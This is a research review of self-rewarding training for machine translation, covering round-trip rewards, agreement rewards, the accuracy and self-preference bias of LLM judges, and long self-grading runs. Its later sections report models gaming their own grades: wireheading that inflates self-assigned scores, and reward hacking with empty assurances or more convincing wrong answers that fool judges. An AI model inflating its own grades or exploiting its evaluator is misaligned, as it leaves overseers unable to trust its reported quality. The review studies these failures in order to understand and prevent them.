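*PROST-LLM* (2026) scores speech translations between English and French by translating them back. A speech recogniser transcribes the original and back-translated speech, and a text metric compares the transcripts. DPO then trains the model on pairs of better and worse translations whose scores differ by at least a set margin, which avoids GRPO's tendency to magnify tiny differences.

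### Journeys through several languages

Passing a translation through more languages makes two errors less likely to cancel, because the other languages may not share the ambiguity. *Trans-Zero* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sends translations through languages chosen at random from English, German, Portuguese, Italian, Chinese and Russian.

For each sentence, the method builds a tree of candidate translations, using the same type of search as Go programs. At each step it picks a promising candidate and derives a new one. To do this, the model either translates the source again with the best candidates so far as examples, or translates a recovered version of the source, which brings in new wording.

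To score a candidate *y*, the model translates it onward into other languages and then back into the source language. With three branches at each of two steps, this gives nine recovered versions. The reward is the larger of two averages:

$$r(y) = \max\left(\overline{S(x_\omega, x)},\; \overline{S(x_\omega, x_d)}\right)$$

Here *x* is the source, *x*<sub>ω</sub> stands for the recovered versions, *x*<sub>d</sub> is a direct back-translation of *y*, and *S* is their similarity as measured by BLEURT. The second average is meant to accommodate free translations, which don't reproduce the source's exact wording when translated back. But it never compares anything with the source, so a candidate about something else entirely could get a high reward if the model translated it consistently afterwards. The first candidates in each tree are also scored on how well the source can be recovered directly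 from them, which limits this problem.

After the search, the program pairs higher-scoring candidates with lower-scoring ones and trains the model to prefer the former. A candidate that fails a language check loses half its score, which discourages copying.

The paper's example shows how the reward can favour literal translations. The source is "If you always harm others, the chickens gonna come home to roost." The winning Chinese translation, with a score of 2.32, is a natural sentence about getting one's comeuppance. The program adds up the scores of duplicates, so the search probably found this sentence several times. Most of the other candidates scored between 0.46 and 0.62. The highest-scoring of those, which has chickens flying back to the nest, beat a plain sentence about suffering retribution, which scored 0.57. The natural translation seems to have won because it was found more often,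 since the literal one translated back better.

The results below are averages over all directions between the six languages on FLORES-200.

| Model | BLEURT | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 65.53 | 77.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.82 | 82.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with Trans-Zero | 75.16 | 83.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, five million translated examples | 75.49 | 84.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 39.46 | 44.89 |
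| Llama 3.1 8B, 5,000 translated examples | 71.61 | 80.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Trans-Zero | 74.86 | 83.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five million translated examples | 75.86 | 83.85 |
| TowerInstruct | 76.15 | 84.45 |

Trans-Zero comes within about a point of the same models trained on five million translated examples. The claim that it uses only untranslated text needs qualifying. The Llama base model couldn't follow translation requests, so the team first trained it on 5,000 translation instructions. Fine-tuning Llama on that many examples already gives over 90% of the improvement on both metrics.

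BLEURT is also part of the reward here, so the COMETKiwi gains are better evidence than the BLEURT scores. It isn't clear why using BLEURT as a reward did no visible harm in Trans-Zero when it ruined Attia and Fikri's Aymara model. Trans-Zero compares several recovered versions, which may make the metric harder to exploit. It may also help that the models know Trans-Zero's languages well.

Zou and colleagues also used the search without any training, to pick the best translation at test time. It raised the scores of Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct by 1.7 points on BLEURT and 2.8 on COMETKiwi, but it raised those of the Llama trained on five million examples by only 0.2 on each. They conclude that the search draws on ability the model already has, and that it adds little once ordinary training has brought that ability out.

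### Agreement against self-judging

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, compared an agreement reward with self-judging on translation. Their method samples 64 translations of a sentence and uses a small embedding model to represent each one's meaning as a vector. It discards outliers and scores each remaining translation by its average similarity to the others. DPO then trains the model to prefer the most typical translation over the least typical one. For self-judging, they used Yuan and colleagues' method, with grades out of five. A third method trained the model to prefer the translation with the highest certainty, measured from the model's own probabilities, over the one with the lowest.

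They tested six Qwen and Llama models on translation from German, French, Russian and Spanish into English. The table shows scores averaged across the four languages. The scores come from a reference-free version of MetricX, rescaled so that higher is better.

| Model | Before | Self-judging | Certainty | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6 | 9.0 | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| Qwen 3B | 18.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 19.9 |
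| Qwen 7B | 16.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 17.7 |
| Llama 1B | 8.9 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3B | 10.3 | 8.8 | 13.8 | 11.1 |
| Llama 8B | 19.7 | 15.8 | 10.5 | 20.3 |

Agreement improved the score in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and language and left the other unchanged. Self-judging improved it in only nine and sometimes made it much worse. Building training pairs by agreement also took at most a few percent of the time that the other two methods needed.

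This counts against self-judging in general, but less so against SSR-Zero. With Qwen 7B, the same size and family as SSR-Zero-7B, self-judging did as well as agreement. Jiang and colleagues' judge also graded 64 translations using only five grades, so many must have tied, whereas SSR-Zero's scale runs from 0 to 100. As a control, Jiang and colleagues trained models on the same pairs with the preference reversed, and concluded that the vote carries real information. Yang and colleagues have no comparable control for their model's scores.

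Agreement is a steady reward because it requires so little of the model. However, the program compares translations only with each other, not with the source text, so if most of them share a mistake, translations with that mistake score higher. The signal should also weaken as training makes the samples more alike.

A round-trip reward compares the back-translation with the original sentence, which the model can't change. This makes it most useful against missing or invented content. *M2PO*, a study of preference training for translation, found that quality-estimation models often overlook partial omissions and hallucinations when the text is fluent. SSR-Zero's judge may well share this weakness, but a round trip can expose omissions because a missing clause usually stays missing when the text is translated back. However, a round trip can't measure style, since a stiff, literal translation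 often recovers more of the original wording than a natural one.

A model that grades a translation can take style into account, and it can mark *Bank* as wrong in the German example even if the word translates back correctly. But nothing outside the model corrects the grade when it is wrong. The two signals fail in different cases, so combining them could help, as adding COMET seems to have helped SSR-X-Zero. It would not help where a single misunderstanding affects every step. A model that assumes the two nurses with the men's world record are women will use the feminine word in most of its Czech translations, translate it back to "nurses" without loss, and find no error when it grades the result.

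## How accurately and how fairly language models judge their own translations

SSR-Zero can only learn from differences between translations that its judge can detect. Yang and colleagues published four of the judge's verdicts but did not measure how often it is right.

| Sentence | Translation | Judge's comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An English sentence in which Zhu Yuling leads 4-2 in the fourth set | Gives the player a different name | Wrong name, and an added "caused" | 70 |
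| A Chinese sentence about reapplying sunscreen | Ends with "never slack off slacking off" | Repetitive and informal | 70 |
| "ABC was second with 3.26 million viewers." | Correct but awkward Chinese | Grammar and meaning preserved | 100 |
| A Chinese sentence about a low-flying plane | "American passenger Bill Jaynes said that the plane was flying very low." | Leaves out the passengers' country | 80 |

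Yang and colleagues consider the first two verdicts accurate. They would have given the third translation about 85 and the fourth 100, because "American" already names the country and the error the judge reported does not exist.

An awkward sentence outscoring a correct one does no harm in itself, because GRPO never compares translations of different sentences. But the awkward sentence already had full marks, so a more natural version could at best have tied with it. The invented error could also mislead training, because the judge might have scored a candidate with an unnecessary country name above the correct translation.

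Yang and colleagues conclude that the judge detects major errors but can miss poor fluency, and that its scores must be good enough because the translations improved. Four examples are too few to support the first claim. The improvement is weak evidence for the second, since some of it may have come from the format reward or from ability that almost any training would have brought out.

### Accuracy without a reference translation

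Training requires a judge to rank translations of the same sentence, and language models did badly at this in WMT's 2025 test of automatic judges. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 judges on 16 language pairs. Large language models were the best at ranking whole translation systems, but on single segments they lost to three simple measures that compare the translation with a reference. These were chrF, which compares spelling, and YiSi-1 and BERTScore, which compare the meanings of words. The organisers found this result surprising and say it needs more analysis.

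Cohere's tests, in which language models beat XCOMET and a variant of BLEU, do not contradict this, because neither metric was among the winners at WMT. In the same tests, Kocmi and colleagues found that a judge agreed slightly more with humans when it scored fluency and accuracy separately and a program averaged the two scores. SSR-Zero's judge instead gives a single overall score.

The prompt can matter as much as the model. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists independently mark the errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations, two for each source text. They used two of the linguists' annotations as the standard and compared all the other annotations with them, including the third linguist's.

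| Judge | Picked the better of two translations | Found the severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Third linguist | 75.3% | 65.3% |
| Annotators without translation training, shown both translations | 68.0% | 55.7% |
| The same kind of annotators, shown one at a time | 65.0% | 49.8% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 58.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with GEMBA-ESA | 57.3% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with the study's own design | 67.0% | 74.7% |
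| Three models combined | 69.3% | 82.0% |

The GEMBA-ESA prompt is related to SSR-Zero's but also asks the judge to mark errors. With it, GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the severe errors and ranked translations no better than XCOMET. With the study's own prompt design, GPT-5.4 found more severe errors than the third linguist did, but ranked translations less accurately.

That is encouraging for developers who use a large external judge, but it may not help a small model that judges itself. Yang and colleagues cite Qian and colleagues (2024), who found that neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning improved translation scoring by models of about seven billion parameters. SSR-Zero combines a small model with a short prompt, so its judgements are probably much less accurate than the best results in the table.

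Even human experts disagree with each other about a quarter of the time, so no judge could score close to 100% on a test like this. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that on some tasks, models agree with human annotators as well as the annotators agree with each other. Agreement was low in both cases, so the result reflects the difficulty of the task as much as the models' ability.

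### Fluency and faithfulness

The closest available evidence on SSR-Zero's judge concerns a larger related model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three people compare 1,600 pairs of English-to-Chinese translations on faithfulness to the source, fluency and consistency of style. Seven language models then compared the same translations. The table shows how often a model agreed with the human majority when that majority preferred one translation. Cases are easy if all three people agreed and hard if only two did.

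| Criterion and difficulty | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, easy | 43.3% | 63.4% | 68.6% | 57.6% |
| Faithfulness, hard | 26.6% | 49.1% | 57.1% | 43.4% |
| Fluency, easy | 67.1% | 70.2% | 73.2% | 68.2% |
| Fluency, hard | 53.5% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 56.6% |
| Style, easy | 62.0% | 62.7% | 64.3% | 63.8% |
| Style, hard | 55.0% | 56.4% | 57.8% | 57.3% |

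Qwen's poor results on faithfulness are worse than picking a translation at random would give, probably because it often declared a tie, which counts as wrong here. In another part of the study, it rated two translations equally faithful 52.5% of the time but equally fluent only 5.8% of the time.

Yang and colleagues concluded the opposite from their examples. If SSR-Zero's judge behaves like the larger related model, its scores would separate candidates mostly by fluency, and training would improve fluency more than accuracy. The comparison is loose, because SSR-Zero's judge is a tenth of the size and scores translations one at a time, but 1,600 pairs are still better evidence than four examples.

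A judge is often more accurate when it sees two translations together than when it scores them separately, but seeing them together introduces position bias, a tendency to prefer a translation because it comes first or because it comes second. When Gao and colleagues swapped the order, about a third of the verdicts on each criterion changed across the seven models. GPT-4o chose the first translation in 70% of its verdicts on style.

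Combining the three criteria into one verdict removed much of this instability. DeepSeek-R1's combined verdict agreed with humans 65.3% of the time in one order and 65.9% in the other, compared with 61.4% for COMETKiwi-XXL. A training program could also randomize the order of each pair, which would turn position bias into noise. SSR-Zero avoids position bias by scoring each translation separately.

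### Preference for a model's own work

A model can also judge other writers unfairly by favouring its own text. The idea that models do this because they recognise their own text comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 told its own summaries from those of people and the other models 73.5% of the time.

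All three models tended to prefer their own summaries. Better quality could explain this for some of the models but not for all of them, because if GPT-4 and Llama 2 each prefer their own summary of the same article, at least one of those judgements is wrong.

Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were right more than 90% of the time, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. The same relationship held when the team trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels. In another test, the team swapped the author labels on the summaries. On one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary labelled as their own. The team says none of this proves that recognition causes the preference.

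When the models rated summaries one at a time, as SSR-Zero's judge does with translations, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still showed signs of self-preference. The seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave all the writers similar scores. A small judge may be fairer than a large one, but perhaps only because it can't tell the texts apart.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured the same tendency in translation. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, with 200 texts for each of six language directions. These included translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, for which models have little training text. Each model translated every text and graded all three translations from 1 to 6 without a reference. The team converted the grades into ranks, with 1 the best, and defined a model's self-bias as the rank it gives itself minus the average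 rank that the others give it:

$$\text{bias}(i) = \text{rank}_i(i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \text{rank}_j(i)$$

Here *n* is the number of models, and rank<sub>j</sub>(*i*) is the average rank model *j* gives model *i*. A negative value means the model ranks itself higher than the others rank it. For example, when each model graded translations of texts it had written, Claude gave itself an average rank of 1.123. Gemini and GPT-4.1 gave Claude 1.564 and 1.782 on their own texts, a mean of 1.673, so Claude's self-bias was 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550. All three models ranked themselves first.

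Part of this bias could arise because a model may write texts it finds easy to translate. For translation into English, the table shows the bias from writing the test separately from the bias from grading it.

| Setup | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes the texts, MetricX grades | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| People wrote the texts, the model grades | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
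| The model writes the texts and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues' claim that the two biases compound each other fits only Claude well. Adding self-grading to self-written texts increased the bias for all three models, but for Gemini and GPT-4.1, self-grading alone produced more bias than the two together. The texts differed between the setups, so these results aren't strictly comparable.

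The middle row is the most relevant to SSR-Zero, which also grades translations of texts that people wrote, and it shows a clear bias of about a third of a rank or more. The bias was close to zero in the other direction, from English into Bemba and Aymara (−0.11 for Gemini, 0.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.10 for Claude).

Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to the source texts. Models write repetitively in languages they know poorly, and each may handle its own repetitions better than the others do. That can't explain the results for grading alone, where people wrote the sources. Alternatively, each model may misunderstand Bemba or Aymara in its own way. It would then misread the source when grading as it did when translating, so its own translation would look right and the others would look wrong. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. If it is correct, part of the measured self-bias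 comes from poor comprehension rather than favouritism.

For Chinese to English, one of SSR-Zero's two translation directions, self-preference almost disappeared because nearly every translation got the top score. Gemini gave its own translations an average of 6.000 out of 6 and those of each of its two rivals 5.998. This scoring is fair, but a model could learn almost nothing from it because the scores barely differ.

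This study uses the judgements of two other models as its standard of comparison, and those models may have biases of their own. Gao and colleagues compared model judges with people. They had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge translations by slightly older versions of themselves. Both favoured these translations more than the human annotators did, on every criterion and for both English-to-Chinese and Russian-to-Chinese translation. The paper shows this only in a chart, so the exact size of the bias isn't clear.

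Literary translation may need such checks most, because its quality depends so much on style. According to *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), studies of literary translation by language models rarely include them.

### Biases among candidates from one model

All these studies compare text from different writers. In self-rewarding training, the same model writes every candidate, so there is no rival to treat unfairly. To see what remains of the problem, suppose that the judge's score for candidate *i* has four parts:

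$$s_i = q_i + b + c_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here *q*<sub>i</sub> is the candidate's true quality, *b* is a fixed bonus for the model's own work, *c*<sub>i</sub> is a consistent bias for or against that candidate, and *ε*<sub>i</sub> is random error. When scores stay below the limit of 100, normalisation removes *b* and random errors tend to average out, but *c*<sub>i</sub> remains.

The table shows two judges' scores for the same four translations, with the resulting advantages in brackets. One judge adds 10 points to every translation, and the other adds 20 points to the two translations with the most familiar wording.

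| Translation | True quality | Same bonus for all | Bonus for familiar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar wording | 70 | 80 (−1.34) | 90 (0.45) |
| B, familiar wording | 75 | 85 (−0.45) | 95 (1.34) |
| C, less familiar wording | 80 | 90 (0.45) | 80 (−1.34) |
| D, less familiar wording | 85 | 95 (1.34) | 85 (−0.45) |

Both judges overrate the model by 10 points on average, so a study that compared the model's average score with other judges' scores would find the same self-preference in each. But training with the first judge does no harm, while training with the second makes the model's translations worse. We therefore can't tell from the figures reported by Xu, Panickssery, Gao and their respective colleagues how much damage self-preference would do in SSR-Zero.

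Language models plausibly give higher scores to familiar wording. Gao and colleagues suggest that judges favour text to which they themselves assign a high probability, and Xu and colleagues cite similar explanations. If so, training a model on its own judgements would make its most likely phrasing even more likely, at the expense of rarer and possibly better choices. The effect could be worst for idioms and literature. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* cites research in which quality-estimation metrics preferred literal translations of idioms, and warns that language models may mark down creative solutions.

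A model's most probable wording is often good, so favouring it isn't always a mistake. The certainty reward that Jiang and colleagues tested also favours probable wording. It helped four of their six models but made the other two much worse, which gives some idea of the risk.

None of the studies here measures this bias in a self-judge. Researchers could test for it by having people rate all 16 candidates for a set of sentences, then comparing the judge's scores for candidates that people rated equally. The judge would be rewarding familiarity if it consistently gave higher scores to the candidates that the model was more likely to write.

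*Pride and Prejudice* (2024), an earlier paper that Xu and colleagues draw on for their definition, is probably the closest match to self-rewarding training in the literature on self-preference. It finds that self-refinement, in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own output, amplifies self-bias. However, self-refinement doesn't change the model's weights, so the paper can't show what happens when the judge's preferences are used to train the model.

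### Errors that the translator and judge share

The translator and judge can also share a misreading, as in the Czech nurses example. If all 16 candidates contain the resulting mistake, the judge's error affects every score equally and cancels out, so the model never learns to correct the mistake. The outcome is worse if a few candidates are right, because the judge will mark them down and training will make them rarer.

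*CULTURE-CMT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Chinese social media. A commenter writes that they can watch anyone except 紫薇 (Ziwei), who has no fighting spirit. Read alone, this looks like a remark about a character in a well-known television drama. The post above it is about the Rome Masters tennis tournament, where 紫薇 is a nickname for the player Alexander Zverev. SSR-Zero's judge is given only the sentence that the translator was given. If the model misread the name and one of its candidate translations still used "Zverev", the judge would probably deduct points for a wrong name, as it did with Zhu Yuling.

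How often this happens in self-rewarding training is unknown. The weaker judges' poor results on Pali texts suggest that the problem is real, but weaker judges also make more errors in general, which could also explain the results. A cleaner test would ask a model to find its own mistakes and equally serious mistakes by another model of the same ability. If it missed more of its own, the difference would measure the shared errors.

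More scores from the same model wouldn't correct a shared misreading, but outside information might. Wu, Li and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter judge on 200,000 translations, 40,000 labelled for quality by people and the rest by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge read each comment together with the post above it. On a balanced test of 432 translations, it agreed with people 73.1% of the time about whether a translation worked. When a search tool looked up slang and names for it, agreement rose to 77.3%, or 18 more correct verdicts.

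## Theory and long training runs in which a model grades itself

SSR-Zero's training lasted about 410 steps, too few to show what happens when a model trains on its own scores for much longer. Other researchers have run longer experiments in mathematics and programming, where a program can check every answer and show when a model's scores for its own work are wrong. These experiments apply to translation only by analogy, because a text has no single correct translation.

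### Wireheading

Wireheading is the most direct way for self-grading to go wrong. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) defines it as manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The name comes from 1954 experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and ignored food. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. A translation model that learns which wording a metric overrates is hacking its reward, but it is wireheading only if it sets the score itself.

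In their formal model, the reward depends on an observation, such as a reported score, and not on the true state of the world. An ordinary task action can change the observation only by changing the world, while a wireheading action changes the observation directly. With rewards between 0 and 1, Africa and Ting make three assumptions:

- A wireheading action *a*<sub>w</sub> always brings an expected reward of 1.
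- No task action brings an expected reward above *r*<sub>task</sub>, which is less than 1.
- The wireheading action is available in every state.

From these they prove that the best policy always chooses *a*<sub>w</sub>. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the discount that each step of delay applies to future rewards. An agent that always wireheads collects 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), which is the most that any agent can get. An agent that starts with a task action *a* gets at most *r*<sub>task</sub> now and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The difference in value is therefore

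$$Q^*(s, a_w) - Q^*(s, a) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

If the best honest work earns 0.8 on average, choosing manipulation instead is worth at least 0.2 more. Better honest work reduces this advantage but never removes it, however much future rewards are discounted.

The lemma follows almost directly from its assumptions, because if one action always brings a perfect score, no other action can beat it. It also describes the best policy, which training may not find. But the assumptions fit one kind of self-grading exactly. If a model writes both an answer and a grade, and the grade is its reward, then giving full marks to nonsense is a wireheading action.

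### Training on the grade itself

Africa and Ting tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | true score |
| Honest | yes | true score |
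| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade |

The last two conditions use the same grading prompt, so any difference between them comes from making the grade the reward. On summarisation, the reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Grade inflation, the average grade minus average accuracy, was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when training ignored it. Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition and near or below zero in the Honest one. Mistral-7B inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn the task while inflating its grades.

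Africa and Ting suggest that models turn to manipulation sooner when a task is ambiguous. The scoring may also explain part of the high figure for summaries. "Accuracy" on this task is ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording with a human summary and, like BLEU, gives good paraphrases low scores. A model might fairly grade a decent summary at 0.75 when its ROUGE score is 0.20, and this would count as inflation of 0.55. The difference of 0.37 between the two conditions is better evidence of the reward's effect.

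Summarisation is the closest of the three tasks to translation, but SSR-Zero's training differs in an important way. In the Selfgrade condition, the update for an answer *y* with grade *g* is proportional to

$$(g - b)\,\nabla_\theta\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(g \mid x, y)\right]$$

where *b* is a running average of recent rewards. The second logarithm makes the grade itself more probable whenever it is above average, so the model learns to give high grades. SSR-Zero has no such term, because it reinforces only the actor's output, but its model can still learn to write translations that the judge overrates.

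### Longer runs with a separate judging step

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) uses a design much closer to SSR-Zero's. Its method, RLME, gives an evaluator the problem, the model's solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigns to "Yes". A variant of GRPO then compares six solutions to the same problem. As in SSR-Zero, training reinforces the solutions but not the verdicts.

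Acting as its own live judge during training, Qwen3-4B-Base went from about 30% to over 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Across six runs, it improved almost exactly as fast as a model trained on the true answers. Part of the rise probably came from learning the format, since an answer counted only if the model put it in a marked box, but the model trained on true answers had the same benefit. This is stronger evidence for self-judging than SSR-Zero's results, because the results were checked against exact answers rather than scored by imperfect metrics, and they can be compared with a run that used a perfect reward.

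In RLME, live and frozen judges did about equally well, which Rentschler and Roberts take as a sign that training hardly changes a model's ability to judge. In SSR-Zero, the live judge did clearly better for translation into Chinese. The way the judges answer might explain the difference. RLME reads the probability of one word, so even an untrained base model gives a usable verdict. SSR-Zero's judge has to follow instructions and write a number, which a live judge can get better at during training.

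In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this explanation. They trained two versions of Qwen3-1.7B to solve arithmetic puzzles using their own verdicts, with two wordings of the judging prompt. The version that could already follow instructions improved with both wordings, but the base model improved with only one. However, SSR-Zero provides evidence against this explanation, because its frozen Instruct judge did little better than the frozen base model.

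Rentschler and Roberts then continued the self-judged run far beyond the point where accuracy stopped rising. Accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept increasing. The solutions became full of empty assurances that no other answer was logically possible, or repeated the final answer many times. They attribute this to the evaluator's tendency to agree with the text it is given. SSR-Zero prevents this particular exploit because its judge receives the translation but not the reasoning before it. But the collapse shows that a model can learn to exploit its judge even when training never rewards the verdict itself.

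Freezing the judge might not help. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer the same kind of problems without writing out their reasoning and then judge their answers. The models were trained by DPO to prefer the answers they accepted. After two rounds, the four-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the wrong answers, 89% compared with 65% before training, so the answers had become more convincing. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, acceptance stayed level and accuracy rose slightly.

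The gap between the acceptance rate *p* and the accuracy *a* follows from the judge's two kinds of error:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR} \;\leq\; 1 - a$$

FPR is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and FNR is the share of right answers it rejects. A model that is right 20% of the time can therefore overstate its accuracy by up to 80 points, while one that is right 90% of the time can overstate it by at most 10. When Zhou let the models reason, their starting accuracy was 76–88% and the gap was 9 to 13 points.

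Much the same should apply to translations, even though they are not simply right or wrong. A model that translates well between English and Chinese makes few serious errors that its judge could wrongly accept. The danger is greater in languages that the model handles poorly, such as Gujarati.

### More judges or a few true answers

In two studies, using several different judges instead of one did not stop trained models from getting bad answers accepted. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four judges: the model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found empty phrases that most of the judges accepted. Zhou required judges from three model families to agree unanimously, and they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after self-training, up from 44% before it. Using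 such a panel as the reward during training did not help either.

According to Zhou, this happens because all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Training makes wrong answers look more plausible, which raises every judge's score together. A panel of translation judges would probably cancel out the quirks of individual models, but not a preference they all share, such as favouring fluent text over accurate text.

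Giving the judge correct answers worked much better. Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the judge's prompt for a random share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run when 10% of the prompts included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did.

They suggest that the true answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness, but the form of the reward, a log probability, may matter too. Suppose a judge with the true answer gives a right solution a 0.99 probability of "Yes" and a wrong one 0.001. The two rewards then differ by ln(0.99/0.001) ≈ 6.9. A judge without the answer, fooled by the wrong solution, might give 0.99 and 0.95, and the rewards would differ by only 0.04. RLME does not divide by the standard deviation, so in a batch of 96 problems, the one with a true answer could outweigh the other 95 combined.

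SSR-Zero would remove this advantage, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Unless many of the other groups had tied scores, 1% of the sentences would supply only about 1% of the training signal. So in SSR-Zero, the same remedy might need a larger share of checked sentences or a version of GRPO without the division.

### When self-judgement has something to teach

These runs began well because the judge could tell some right answers from wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could gain from this before any training takes place. They sample many answers from a model *f*, have a verifier *g* score them, and keep or favour the ones with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement in average quality, *J*:

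$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here *û*<sub>g</sub> is the verifier's score and *w* turns it into a weight. When a model judges itself, *f* and *g* are the same model. If people rate a model's translations 80 on average, and rate the ones the model would keep 84, the gap is 4 points. If the gap is zero, the model can't learn anything useful from its own scores.

The gap varied greatly between tasks. The table shows results for two Qwen-2 models, in percentage points. The ranges for trivia come from two ways of choosing which answers to keep.

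| Task | 7B, accuracy | 7B, gap | 72B, accuracy | 72B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 29.1 | −0.05 to 0.8 | 41.5 | −0.05 to 0.3 |
| Sudoku, four by four | 2.1 | −0.07 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, so even the large model gained almost nothing. Only the largest models gained from checking sudokus, although checking one is much easier than solving it. On mathematics, very small models and the older Llama 2 7B also had no useful gap with nearly every method of checking.

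Translation probably combines both kinds of task. Knowing that 创新高 means setting a new record is like answering a trivia question, and a model that doesn't know the phrase will not learn it from its own scores. Noticing a missing clause is more like checking a sudoku. Song and colleagues did not test translation, but researchers could measure the gap for SSR-Zero's starting model by having people rate the translations it scores highest among its own attempts.

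When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on answers the models themselves had approved, the positive gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied. After training, the models were more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, probably because they could not recognise rare correct answers. In translation, a model could similarly lose unusual but better wordings that the judge does not recognise as better.

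Song and colleagues also found that combining several ways of checking increased the gap when they filtered a fixed set of answers. This seems to conflict with the failure of RLME's panel, but training keeps producing new answers and reinforces any that the checks wrongly accept.

### Agreement and certainty over long runs

Rewards for agreement or certainty involve no checking at all. He and colleagues show that they make a model more sure of whatever it already favours. Under a majority-vote reward with a KL penalty of strength β, the best response to one round of votes changes the majority answer's probability from *p* to *p*\*, where

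$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds rise by the same factor whether the answer is right or wrong. In practice, each update moves only part of the way. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using a reward for certainty. Its preferred answer changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, in only three cases.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can still improve it if its most common answers are mostly right. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar et al. (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes and at first matched the results of training on correct answers. On the hardest set of problems, however, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The model had learned to write near-random text and then give almost the same final answer to every question, which guarantees perfect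 agreement. He et al. tuned five such rewards and found that nearly every setting eventually failed, with the most stable lasting about 1,000 steps.

SSR-Zero's training stopped at about the step where Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked. The step counts are not directly comparable, because the batches, tasks and rewards all differ, but SSR-Zero's stable scores are little evidence that training would stay stable in a run several times as long. Its judge is given the source sentence, so it should give low scores to a model that produces the same translation for every source. An agreement reward for translation, such as Jiang and colleagues', does not guard against this.

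Self-judging can recover from exploitation when answers are easy to check. In He and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, so simple arithmetic was enough to check a solution. The judge's accuracy dropped around step 200 as the model began to exploit it, then recovered, and true performance kept rising. Arithmetic can't check a translation, so there is less reason to expect a recovery there.

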